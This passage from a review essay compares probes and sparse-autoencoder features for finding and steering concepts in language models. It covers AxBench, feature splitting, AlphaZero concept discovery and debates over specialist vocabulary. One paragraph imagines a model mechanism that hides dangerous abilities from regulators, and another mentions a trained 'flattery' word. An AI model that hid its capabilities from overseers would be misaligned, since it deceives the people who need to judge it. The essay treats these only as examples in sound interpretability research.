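| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
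| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

Most of the sparse autoencoder's deficit in detection came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the best feature, its AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But word counts scored 0.914 and the best method only 0.942, so the detection test mostly measures vocabulary. It provides little evidence about concepts like politeness, where wording can mislead. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, so detection scores can't be relied on to predict steering.

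Kantamneni and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, with 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to the sports of named athletes. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and trained an ordinary probe on the 16 or 128 sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, a linear probe. They expected the features to help most under difficult conditions, so they also tried small training sets, unequal classes, wrong labels and test examples unlike the training examples.

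For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data. They did this first without sparse-autoencoder probes among the options, then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average score. Adding them also brought no average gain when training sets were small or classes were unequal. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the sparse-autoencoder probes did worse on average with wrong labels and on new kinds of examples.

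The sparse-autoencoder probes outperformed the other methods on 19.6% of 60 datasets when they could use every token of a text and the other methods could use only the last one. When the other methods could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single unlabelled feature with logistic regression on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They suspected errors in the labels, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of them. By the corrected labels, the two methods were about equally accurate across all the sentences; the feature did much better on the disputed sentences but worse on the rest. Its advantage on the disputed sentences doesn't show that it is the better classifier, because a probe that has learned the original labels well must do badly on exactly those sentences, while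 random guessing would get half of them right.

Features were more useful for exposing a confound. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a punctuation feature separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found that examining the passages that most activated an ordinary probe would have revealed the same confound.

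In biology, *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) tried both approaches on antibiotic resistance genes. Guntoro and colleagues paired 2,229 resistance genes with other genes from the same genomes, nearly all similar in length and in their share of the letters G and C. This removes much of the genomic style that complicates work on ancestry. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.888, and a probe that learned which positions to emphasise reached 0.977. Some features in Goodfire's dictionary were also more active on genes for resistance to one class of antibiotics. They found the probes more consistent, but they had trained the probes on this kind of data and used the dictionary unchanged. They also chose the features and displayed them on the same examples, so the size of the gap between the two approaches remains unknown.

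### Better steering after choosing other features

Later studies improved on the steering results in *AxBench*. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separated features that respond to particular input words from features that change the output, and found that few do both. A feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary", but steering strongly with it only made the model repeat "school". Steering with a feature for "hair" in a later layer produced a fluent sentence about a girl's untidy hair.

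To find output features, they amplified each feature during a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", measured how much more likely its associated words became, and kept only the features above a threshold. The table gives steering scores for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
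| Sparse autoencoder, only features with strong effects on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement was present before any features were selected. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain that part. The selected features cover only some of the concepts, while the scores for LoRA and prompting are averages over all of them. A fair comparison would score every method on the concepts that remained after selection. The selection also favours concepts with characteristic words, so it might discard a feature for politeness that affects whole sentences.

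Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that Stack Exchange users gave their own posts on subjects such as biology, law and sports. They matched features to tags with an adjusted F1 score and kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering with these features scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* but below prompting. Leaving out the test for effects on output made only a modest difference, so much of the gain comes from better names for the features. This partly supports the use of the features, but the result depends on human labels and again covers only selected concepts.

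Given the later results, it would be wrong to conclude from *AxBench* that sparse-autoencoder features cannot steer a model well, but those results do not overturn the findings on detection. A probe is the better first choice for a concept that experts can already label.

### Why a dictionary may split a curve or a tree

Some domain concepts vary continuously or form a hierarchy, and the sparsity penalty can split them into several features. Suppose a model represents the day of the year as a point on a circle of radius 1, with late December next to early January. Features along the circle's two axes could reconstruct any day exactly, but most days would need two active features, for a total penalty of 2λ.

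Alternatively, the dictionary could have 12 features spaced 30 degrees apart, roughly one per month. Any day can then be represented by the nearest feature alone, which is at most 15 degrees away, so the squared error is at most sin²(15°), or about 0.07. If λ is larger than that, the 12 features have a lower loss on average than the two axes. The researcher then gets a list of months with no sign that they form a cycle. A probe that predicts the sine and cosine of the date would find the circle directly.

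Splitting a concept across several features also gives a good dictionary low scores. If 12 features divide a concept equally and never activate outside it, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/12, so its F1 for the whole concept is 0.15.

When concepts form a tree, a general feature can also fail to activate on some of the specific cases it should cover. Suppose a model represents *E. coli* by adding a direction for bacteria to a direction for the species. A dictionary with those two features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ for each mention of *E. coli*. A single feature that points along the sum incurs only λ, so if the species is common enough in the training data, the dictionary will tend to learn a separate feature for it. The "bacteria" feature then stays inactive on *E. coli*, which researchers call absorption. Goodfire avoided this problem in its search for bacterial ancestry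 by fitting a map to a known tree.

Labels can help regroup the features that a concept has been split into. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions were close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, and suggests using these split features together. The 12 features for dates could be grouped in a similar way, since neighbouring ones would have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

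### Chess concepts that experts may lack

The strongest reason to search without labels is that a model may represent something experts have no concept for. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the program's activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, later looked for concepts that people do not have.

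They did not use a sparse autoencoder. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so for each position the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the continuation AlphaZero prefers, and z⁻(t) is the activation after t moves of a rejected one. The vector therefore represents something that the preferred continuation has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, to focus on what it learned near the end of training.

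Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the earlier version improved more than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

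They tested each concept's novelty by rebuilding its vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the more accurate reconstruction, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set after both filters. The novelty test is indirect, because strong players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

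Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
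| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error is too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, instead of seven.

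The paper calls the study a proof of concept because of the small sample. It also acknowledges that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Unlike the teaching test on the earlier version of AlphaZero, the human test had no control for general learning. Giving the grandmasters new puzzles on concepts they had not studied would have provided one.

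The puzzles also show why such concepts are hard to name. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, and then retreated to the same square. In one continuation, this weakness allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. A second puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that what the two puzzles have in common is not immediately clear.

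The study did not involve a language model. Its method relies on AlphaZero's search to supply pairs of better and worse plans, and on the fact that the strength of a chess move can be measured without asking a person. A language model trained to predict text has no comparable ranking of plans for a polite request. Proteins may suit a similar study better, since a laboratory can measure whether a change suggested by an unnamed feature makes a protein more stable.

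## Arguments for and against drawing on specialist knowledge

Specialists can choose the question, build the labels, and judge what a finding means. These are separate jobs, so an objection to one need not apply to the others. In the AlphaZero study, for example, no chess player labelled positions, but Schut and colleagues still needed grandmasters to find out whether people could learn the resulting concepts.

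| Job | In a study of legal precedent | In research on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Decide which uses of precedent matter to courts | Psychologists asked whether children understand false beliefs long before anyone asked it about a model |
| Building the labels | Mark which earlier cases bind the court | Biologists built the bacterial tree that Goodfire compared with Evo 2 |
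| Judging the finding | Say whether a result concerns precedent or only famous courts | Goldenberg and Gross disputed that Claude has "functional emotions" |

### Knowing which questions matter

In its essay on research questions for the Neural Mechanics course, Bau Lab argues that the highest-stakes uses of language models, such as medical diagnosis and legal research, are almost all outside computer science. Interpretability researchers have strong intuitions about what matters for AI safety but weak ones about what matters in a hospital or a court. A lawyer researching a case with a model, for example, needs to know whether it understands precedent or is making up citations. The essay advises machine-learning students to watch how the specialist on their team reacts to an idea. Excitement is information the students could not have produced themselves, while a shrug may mean that nobody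 in the field cares about the phenomenon.

Politeness partly supports this argument. Linguists have long had a detailed theory of it and a large set of requests rated for politeness, yet searches found no study of politeness itself inside a current language model. Since the data exist, a lack of data can't explain the gap. Machine-learning researchers may not have thought the question important, or they may have avoided it because word counts can already be used to detect politeness nearly as well as people do.

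Machine-learning researchers can find good questions without recruiting specialists when the concepts are ones that every educated person knows. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, didn't need a geographer to ask whether Llama 2 contains a map of the world. Finding good questions is harder for a concept like the burden of proof, because the informative cases are defences that shift the burden to the accused, and an outsider may not know that these exist.

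A specialist can also choose a question that nobody can answer yet. Bau Lab quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it. A psychiatrist might most want to know how a model reaches a diagnosis of depression, but if clinicians disagree about many of the cases, a probe has no reliable labels to learn from. Someone who knows the methods therefore has to help choose the question.

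### Definitions from outside machine learning

*Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2024) argues that linguistics provides a metalanguage, a set of precise terms for describing language, which researchers can connect to what they find inside a model. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald, linguists who study language models, make the stronger claim that anyone explaining how a model handles language has to use concepts from linguistics "or else reinvent them".

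A precise definition of deception can help researchers distinguish mechanisms that look similar. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, start from the standard view in philosophy that deceiving means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. Jokes, fiction and honest mistakes can contain false statements without meeting this definition. They imagine three mechanisms inside a model. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one responds to a description of chest pain by sending the user to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A researcher who labelled examples by whether the model held back information would put all three in the same class. A probe trained on those labels could be highly accurate but useless for deciding which mechanism to remove.

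Reinventing a discipline's ideas might be healthy, because newcomers don't inherit its mistakes. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar case from 2021, when researchers from the AI safety community turned to language models. Researchers who had studied the inside of language models for years complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of the BlackBoxNLP workshop, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. This is only indirect evidence, because the newcomers neglected expertise in interpretability, not in an outside discipline. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit them with much of the field's energy and popularity, so ignoring earlier work had drawbacks but didn't stop progress.

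### Confounds that outsiders miss

The best-documented examples of specialists catching confounds come from philosophy. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described this as extracting a model's internal belief. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes often failed on new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state inside a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it to guide appropriate behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the first problem and ran interventions to address the second.

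Research on introspection, a model's access to its own internal states, followed a similar course. Early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. But a model can describe itself correctly because its training data describes similar systems. The philosopher Robert Long pointed this out in 2023 and proposed experiments to control for it. He later worked with machine-learning researchers on a test in which one model predicts its own behaviour and a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, predicts the same behaviour. If the first model does better, it probably has information about itself that an observer lacks.

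Philosophers have also criticised the methods. Researchers studied grammatical number using iterative null space projection, which repeatedly removes probe directions. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that this method can't separate the intended concept from a confounding one. If plural nouns in the training data were also rarer than singular ones, the removed directions could include word frequency. The experiments that shifted "cat" towards the plural are less vulnerable to this criticism, because a change in word frequency would not be expected to change the verb to "are".

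Non-specialists catch confounds too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that AI-written texts in one dataset more often ended in a full stop, and noticing this takes no training in linguistics. Specialists seem most useful when the confound isn't visible in the data. Someone who looked only at the German labels for semantic roles could not have seen that annotators had converted them from FrameNet. Similarly, only a reader who knows musical notation would notice that two of the chord progressions in the music study can consist of the same four chords.

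Williams and colleagues respond to demands for proof that philosophy helps by listing influential papers that draw on it. These examples show that philosophers have improved some experiments, but not how often machine-learning researchers would have found the problems in those experiments themselves, or how often a specialist's advice didn't help. A better test would be to give several teams the same dataset with planted confounds, assign a specialist to half the teams, and count the confounds each team finds. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Bau Lab reports such a comparison, so their case rests on reasoning and examples.

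### When a model organises the field differently

In its essay arguing for the use of specialists, Bau Lab warns that models may organise a field in ways foreign to the people who work in it. For example, a legal scholar's view of how precedent should work may not match how a model processes it. Bau Lab calls such a mismatch a discovery rather than a failure.

Failing to find an expert's concept in a model is informative only if the test could have found it. The failure to recover Newton's law from the orbit network is informative because Vafa and colleagues recovered the law when they applied the same procedure to a predictor that received the true state. Similarly, a team that probes for precedent and finds nothing has not made a discovery until it shows that its method would detect precedent in a system that uses it.

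Some machine learning researchers doubt that expert concepts can explain what a network does at all. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture shows a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. On this view, networks succeed because they are not limited to concepts that people can state. The orbit network fits this view, but the syntax results fit it less well, because a simple linear map recovers much of a linguist's tree from a network that was never given one. Researchers therefore have to test each expert concept to find out whether it is too simple.

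Philip Resnik put a related doubt to Futrell and Mahowald as a thought experiment. If aliens learned to produce language by reading everything people have written, why would anyone expect their brains to work like ours? They reply by imagining dolphin scientists who study how dolphins catch prey by echolocation, and who then get the chance to examine sharks, which detect electric fields instead. The dolphins would learn which parts of their own method are necessary and which are just one solution. The reply supports using specialists to judge findings, since the dolphins could recognise a difference only if they already understood echolocation. But it doesn't show that labels based on echolocation would be a good way to study sharks.

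### A probe finds only what someone thought to label

A probe needs labels, so it can't find a concept its designer didn't think of. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott writes that starting from a hypothesis gives research structure but can limit what researchers find, because a network may use different categories than people do. Barez and colleagues note that most interpretability research looks for concepts people easily understand, and that concepts without a natural human description remain underexplored.

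In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers may keep finding familiar concepts inside models because of where they look, rather than because models contain little else. Probes, concept vectors and persona vectors all start from something a person has already named. Sparse autoencoders don't, but researchers usually judge their features by whether someone can name them. These methods could therefore miss what the paper calls xeno-representations, which are distinctions that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept.

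This criticism of the evidence is sound, but an accompanying mathematical argument adds less. Pierucci and colleagues define a property as any set of possible internal states, such as all the states in which a refusal direction exceeds a threshold. If activations can take any real value, there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many finite descriptions, so most sets have no description. The same is true of sets of possible mercury heights in a thermometer, so this argument alone doesn't show that models have concepts beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models use any such property, and they haven't run any.

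One proposal is that a candidate for a concept that people lack should meet three conditions: researchers can find it reliably in many contexts, changing it has specific effects, and attempts to describe it remain weak or inconsistent. The last condition depends on who tries to describe the feature. One imagined feature is active for a deceptive promise, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a deceptive cadence, where the harmony leads listeners to expect the home chord but a different chord follows. Someone who didn't know what a deceptive cadence is would see no pattern. Even a simple feature can get a poor description, as the one for Italian places did. Researchers would have to show a mysterious feature to specialists from several fields before they could reasonably claim that people have no concept for it.

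The objection is therefore strong against searching only with specialists' labels, but it increases the need for specialists to judge what an unlabelled search finds. The chess study used grandmasters in this way.

### The argument that existing words are not enough

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) object more generally to using existing human terms. John Hewitt had helped introduce the distance probe for syntax six years earlier. They argue from the premise that people and machines form different concepts. Some exist only in people, some only in machines, and even those that seem shared differ on close inspection. They therefore treat understanding a model as a problem of communication, and people who often need to discuss something they have no word for usually invent one.

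Hewitt and colleagues say that new words, or neologisms, have several advantages. A word that people keep using tends to settle at a useful level of detail, between a full list of a network's calculations and a vague remark about its behaviour. People can combine it with other words. They say new words also reduce confirmation bias. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity followed the sentiment of a text and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

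Their method adds one new word to the look-up table that turns tokens into vectors. They put the word into prompts, pair a preferred response with a rejected one for each prompt, and train only the new vector until the model tends to produce the preferred responses. Since nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

They tried this with Gemma, an open model from Google. One new word made it obey instructions about length much more often. Another stood for variety, which they tested by having the model guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries with a probability of

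1 − (8/9)^10 = 0.69

Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so it found the number within 100 tries only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied more and it succeeded far more often.

Both of these words taught the model a human concept. Only the third experiment used a word for one of the model's own concepts, what Gemma rates as a good response. Gemma scored its own responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Responses to a request for something "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8, and responses to a request for the opposite averaged 3.2. Refusals were often among the lowest-scoring responses, and when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. The word may therefore mean little more than "don't refuse". New words can still be confounded,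 because the training examples determine what they pick out.

Hewitt and colleagues consider four opposing views, one of which is that larger models will come to share human concepts. They reply that models which outperform people will move further from human concepts, since by definition people don't yet know how to do what such models do. But better performance doesn't always require new concepts, as a calculator multiplies faster than any person without using an idea that people lack. There is also evidence that independently trained models come to resemble each other, though Pierucci and colleagues cite a re-analysis that found much weaker agreement after correcting for model size. Even if models do resemble each other, they could share a distinction that no person understands.

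Two other opposing views concern how detailed an explanation should be. One holds that researchers only need a complete map of a model's circuits. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it well. The other holds that the most exact explanation is the best, but nobody would explain a network by its atoms. These replies support using specialist concepts as much as coining new words, since disciplines also develop concepts at a useful level of detail.

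The remaining view is that ordinary language is already sufficient, because people can describe a new idea by combining words they know. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but say that the description could be long and awkward. This concession greatly weakens the "can't" in their paper's title. Their remaining argument is that new words are more convenient, as "house" is more convenient than a description of a house.

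Specialists could easily accept the vocabulary argument, because they often invent words themselves. "Valence", "evidentiality" and "patristic distance" all began as new terms for something that ordinary language described badly. The argument is a good reason not to treat a discipline's current terms as complete, but a weaker reason to work without the discipline, because explaining how sentiment_M differs from sentiment requires knowing what psychologists and linguists mean by sentiment.

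Hewitt and colleagues cite the AlphaZero study as evidence that people can learn alien concepts. They say that it taught such concepts to grandmasters, but the study had no control for general learning, so the players' improvement is weaker support than they suggest.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), provides evidence for both sides. The researchers trained new words for concepts such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked the model what each word meant. They put the model's description into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. The models could often describe the new words in ordinary language, which supports the view that existing vocabulary is enough. But some descriptions included "machine-only synonyms", words that look unrelated to a person but change the model's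 behaviour in a similar way. Flattery already has a name, so the experiment is weaker evidence about concepts that people lack.

### Construct validity cuts both ways

If a researcher names a direction "belief" or "anxiety", readers may assume the model has everything that goes with belief or anxiety in people. Psychologists check such names by assessing construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on tests of language models, traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed it for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity has several parts, which the table applies to a probe for politeness.

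| Kind of validity | Question about the probe |
|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of politeness? |
| Content | Do the examples include hints and compliments as well as "please"? |
| Ecological | Does the probe work on real conversations? |
| Predictive | Does its score predict how the model will reply later? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of politeness? |
| Discriminant | Does it give different results from a probe for formality? |

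A specialist is an obvious choice to answer these questions, especially those about content and discriminant validity, which require a list of what politeness includes and what people confuse it with. But a specialist's test may rely on assumptions about people that don't hold for a model. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) counts a language model's responses as externally valid when they lead to the same psychological model as human responses do. A language model with stable traits arranged in a non-human way would fail this test, and one that had learned to imitate the usual pattern of human answers could pass without having the traits.

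Linguists have a similar dispute over "impossible languages", invented languages that break rules all known human languages seem to follow. Some argue that if a language model learns such a language as easily as English, we can learn nothing about human language from the model. This assumes that people could not learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. If that result is right, people would fail the test too. Noticing this required a linguist's knowledge, because an outsider would have had no reason to doubt the assumption.

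Futrell and Mahowald make the same kind of objection to a test by Murphy and colleagues, who told leading models that "glart" can mean a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald weren't sure of the answer themselves, though they admit picking an especially odd item. They add that a model may use different processes to answer questions about grammar than to write ordinary sentences, which is consistent with the poor match between the results of questions and probes in *Holmes*.

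*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests a compromise in which researchers start from questions in established psychological scales, ask experts to review every prompt for confounds, and give the result a modest name. Its worked example measures "self-referential response consistency" rather than "LLM selfhood". This approach draws on specialists' experience with tests without assuming that the model has the human trait.

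Using modest names for the parts of a model has already helped research on belief. Steele and colleagues called the parts they found a "value slot" and a "router", and they report in a companion paper that the same parts also handle pictures and fiction. If they had called the router a "belief module", this finding would have looked like an exception that needed explaining. Specialists' terms can also overstate a result, as when He and colleagues called a probe's accuracy "competence".

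### Disagreement, cost and narrow findings

Specialists disagree about their own concepts, so a machine-learning team has to decide whose version to use. Futrell and Mahowald replied to commentators from six disciplines, and the linguists among them disagreed about whether language models are relevant to linguistics. The choice of version matters in practice. For example, the same model seemed to fit one style of syntax tree better than another.

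Williams and colleagues reply with an argument from the philosophy of science. Biologists study the same animal as a set of molecules, cells or organs, and none of these descriptions is the only correct one. Different descriptions of a network may likewise suit different purposes, such as predicting its errors or controlling its output. This makes disagreement between experts less worrying, provided that researchers state their purpose. Disagreement can even be useful when it leads to a test. Goldenberg and Gross rejected the term "functional emotions" but also said what evidence would change their minds, so other researchers can design experiments to look for it.

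Futrell and Mahowald give a different reply, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. A concept can be useful for explaining behaviour even if no single part of the system corresponds to it. For example, you believe that the moon is not made of cheese, but you probably had no stored thought about it before reading this sentence. A linguist's rule could describe a model's behaviour accurately in the same way. However, someone who accepts this reply can keep a favourite concept whatever the probes find, so the concept should at least have to predict the model's behaviour in new cases better than rival concepts do.

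Labelling also takes a lot of work. The politeness corpus needed five ratings for each of more than 10,000 requests, and a study of legal precedent would need several lawyers to read each pair of cases. This objection applies only to building labels, since choosing a question or checking a result may take a specialist a few hours. It is also weaker in fields such as syntax and protein biology, where researchers can use existing annotations. A small set of good examples may be more useful than a large set of poor ones. Another 10,000 ratings of ordinary requests would not separate politeness from its usual markers, but a few hundred rude requests with "please" and considerate ones without it might.

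Finally, a finding about one field may not apply to others, or even to the same field in another country, as Kim and colleagues warned about American politics. Bau Lab therefore recommends concepts that matter in several fields, such as causation, which bears on moral reasoning, scientific explanation and legal liability. This is sensible, but fields can use the same word for different concepts. In law, an act can be one of the causes of an injury without making anyone liable, a distinction physicists don't make. A probe trained on physics examples might fail on legal ones for that reason alone, and explaining the failure would require legal knowledge.

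A question about one specific ability can also lead researchers to a more general mechanism. Trott warns that researchers may give a component a narrow function because they have tested it on only one task. The lookback mechanism could easily have been mistaken for one specific to belief, though much of it seems to be general bookkeeping. Psychology supplied the question that led to the mechanism, and also the false-photograph test, which can check whether such a mechanism is specific to belief.
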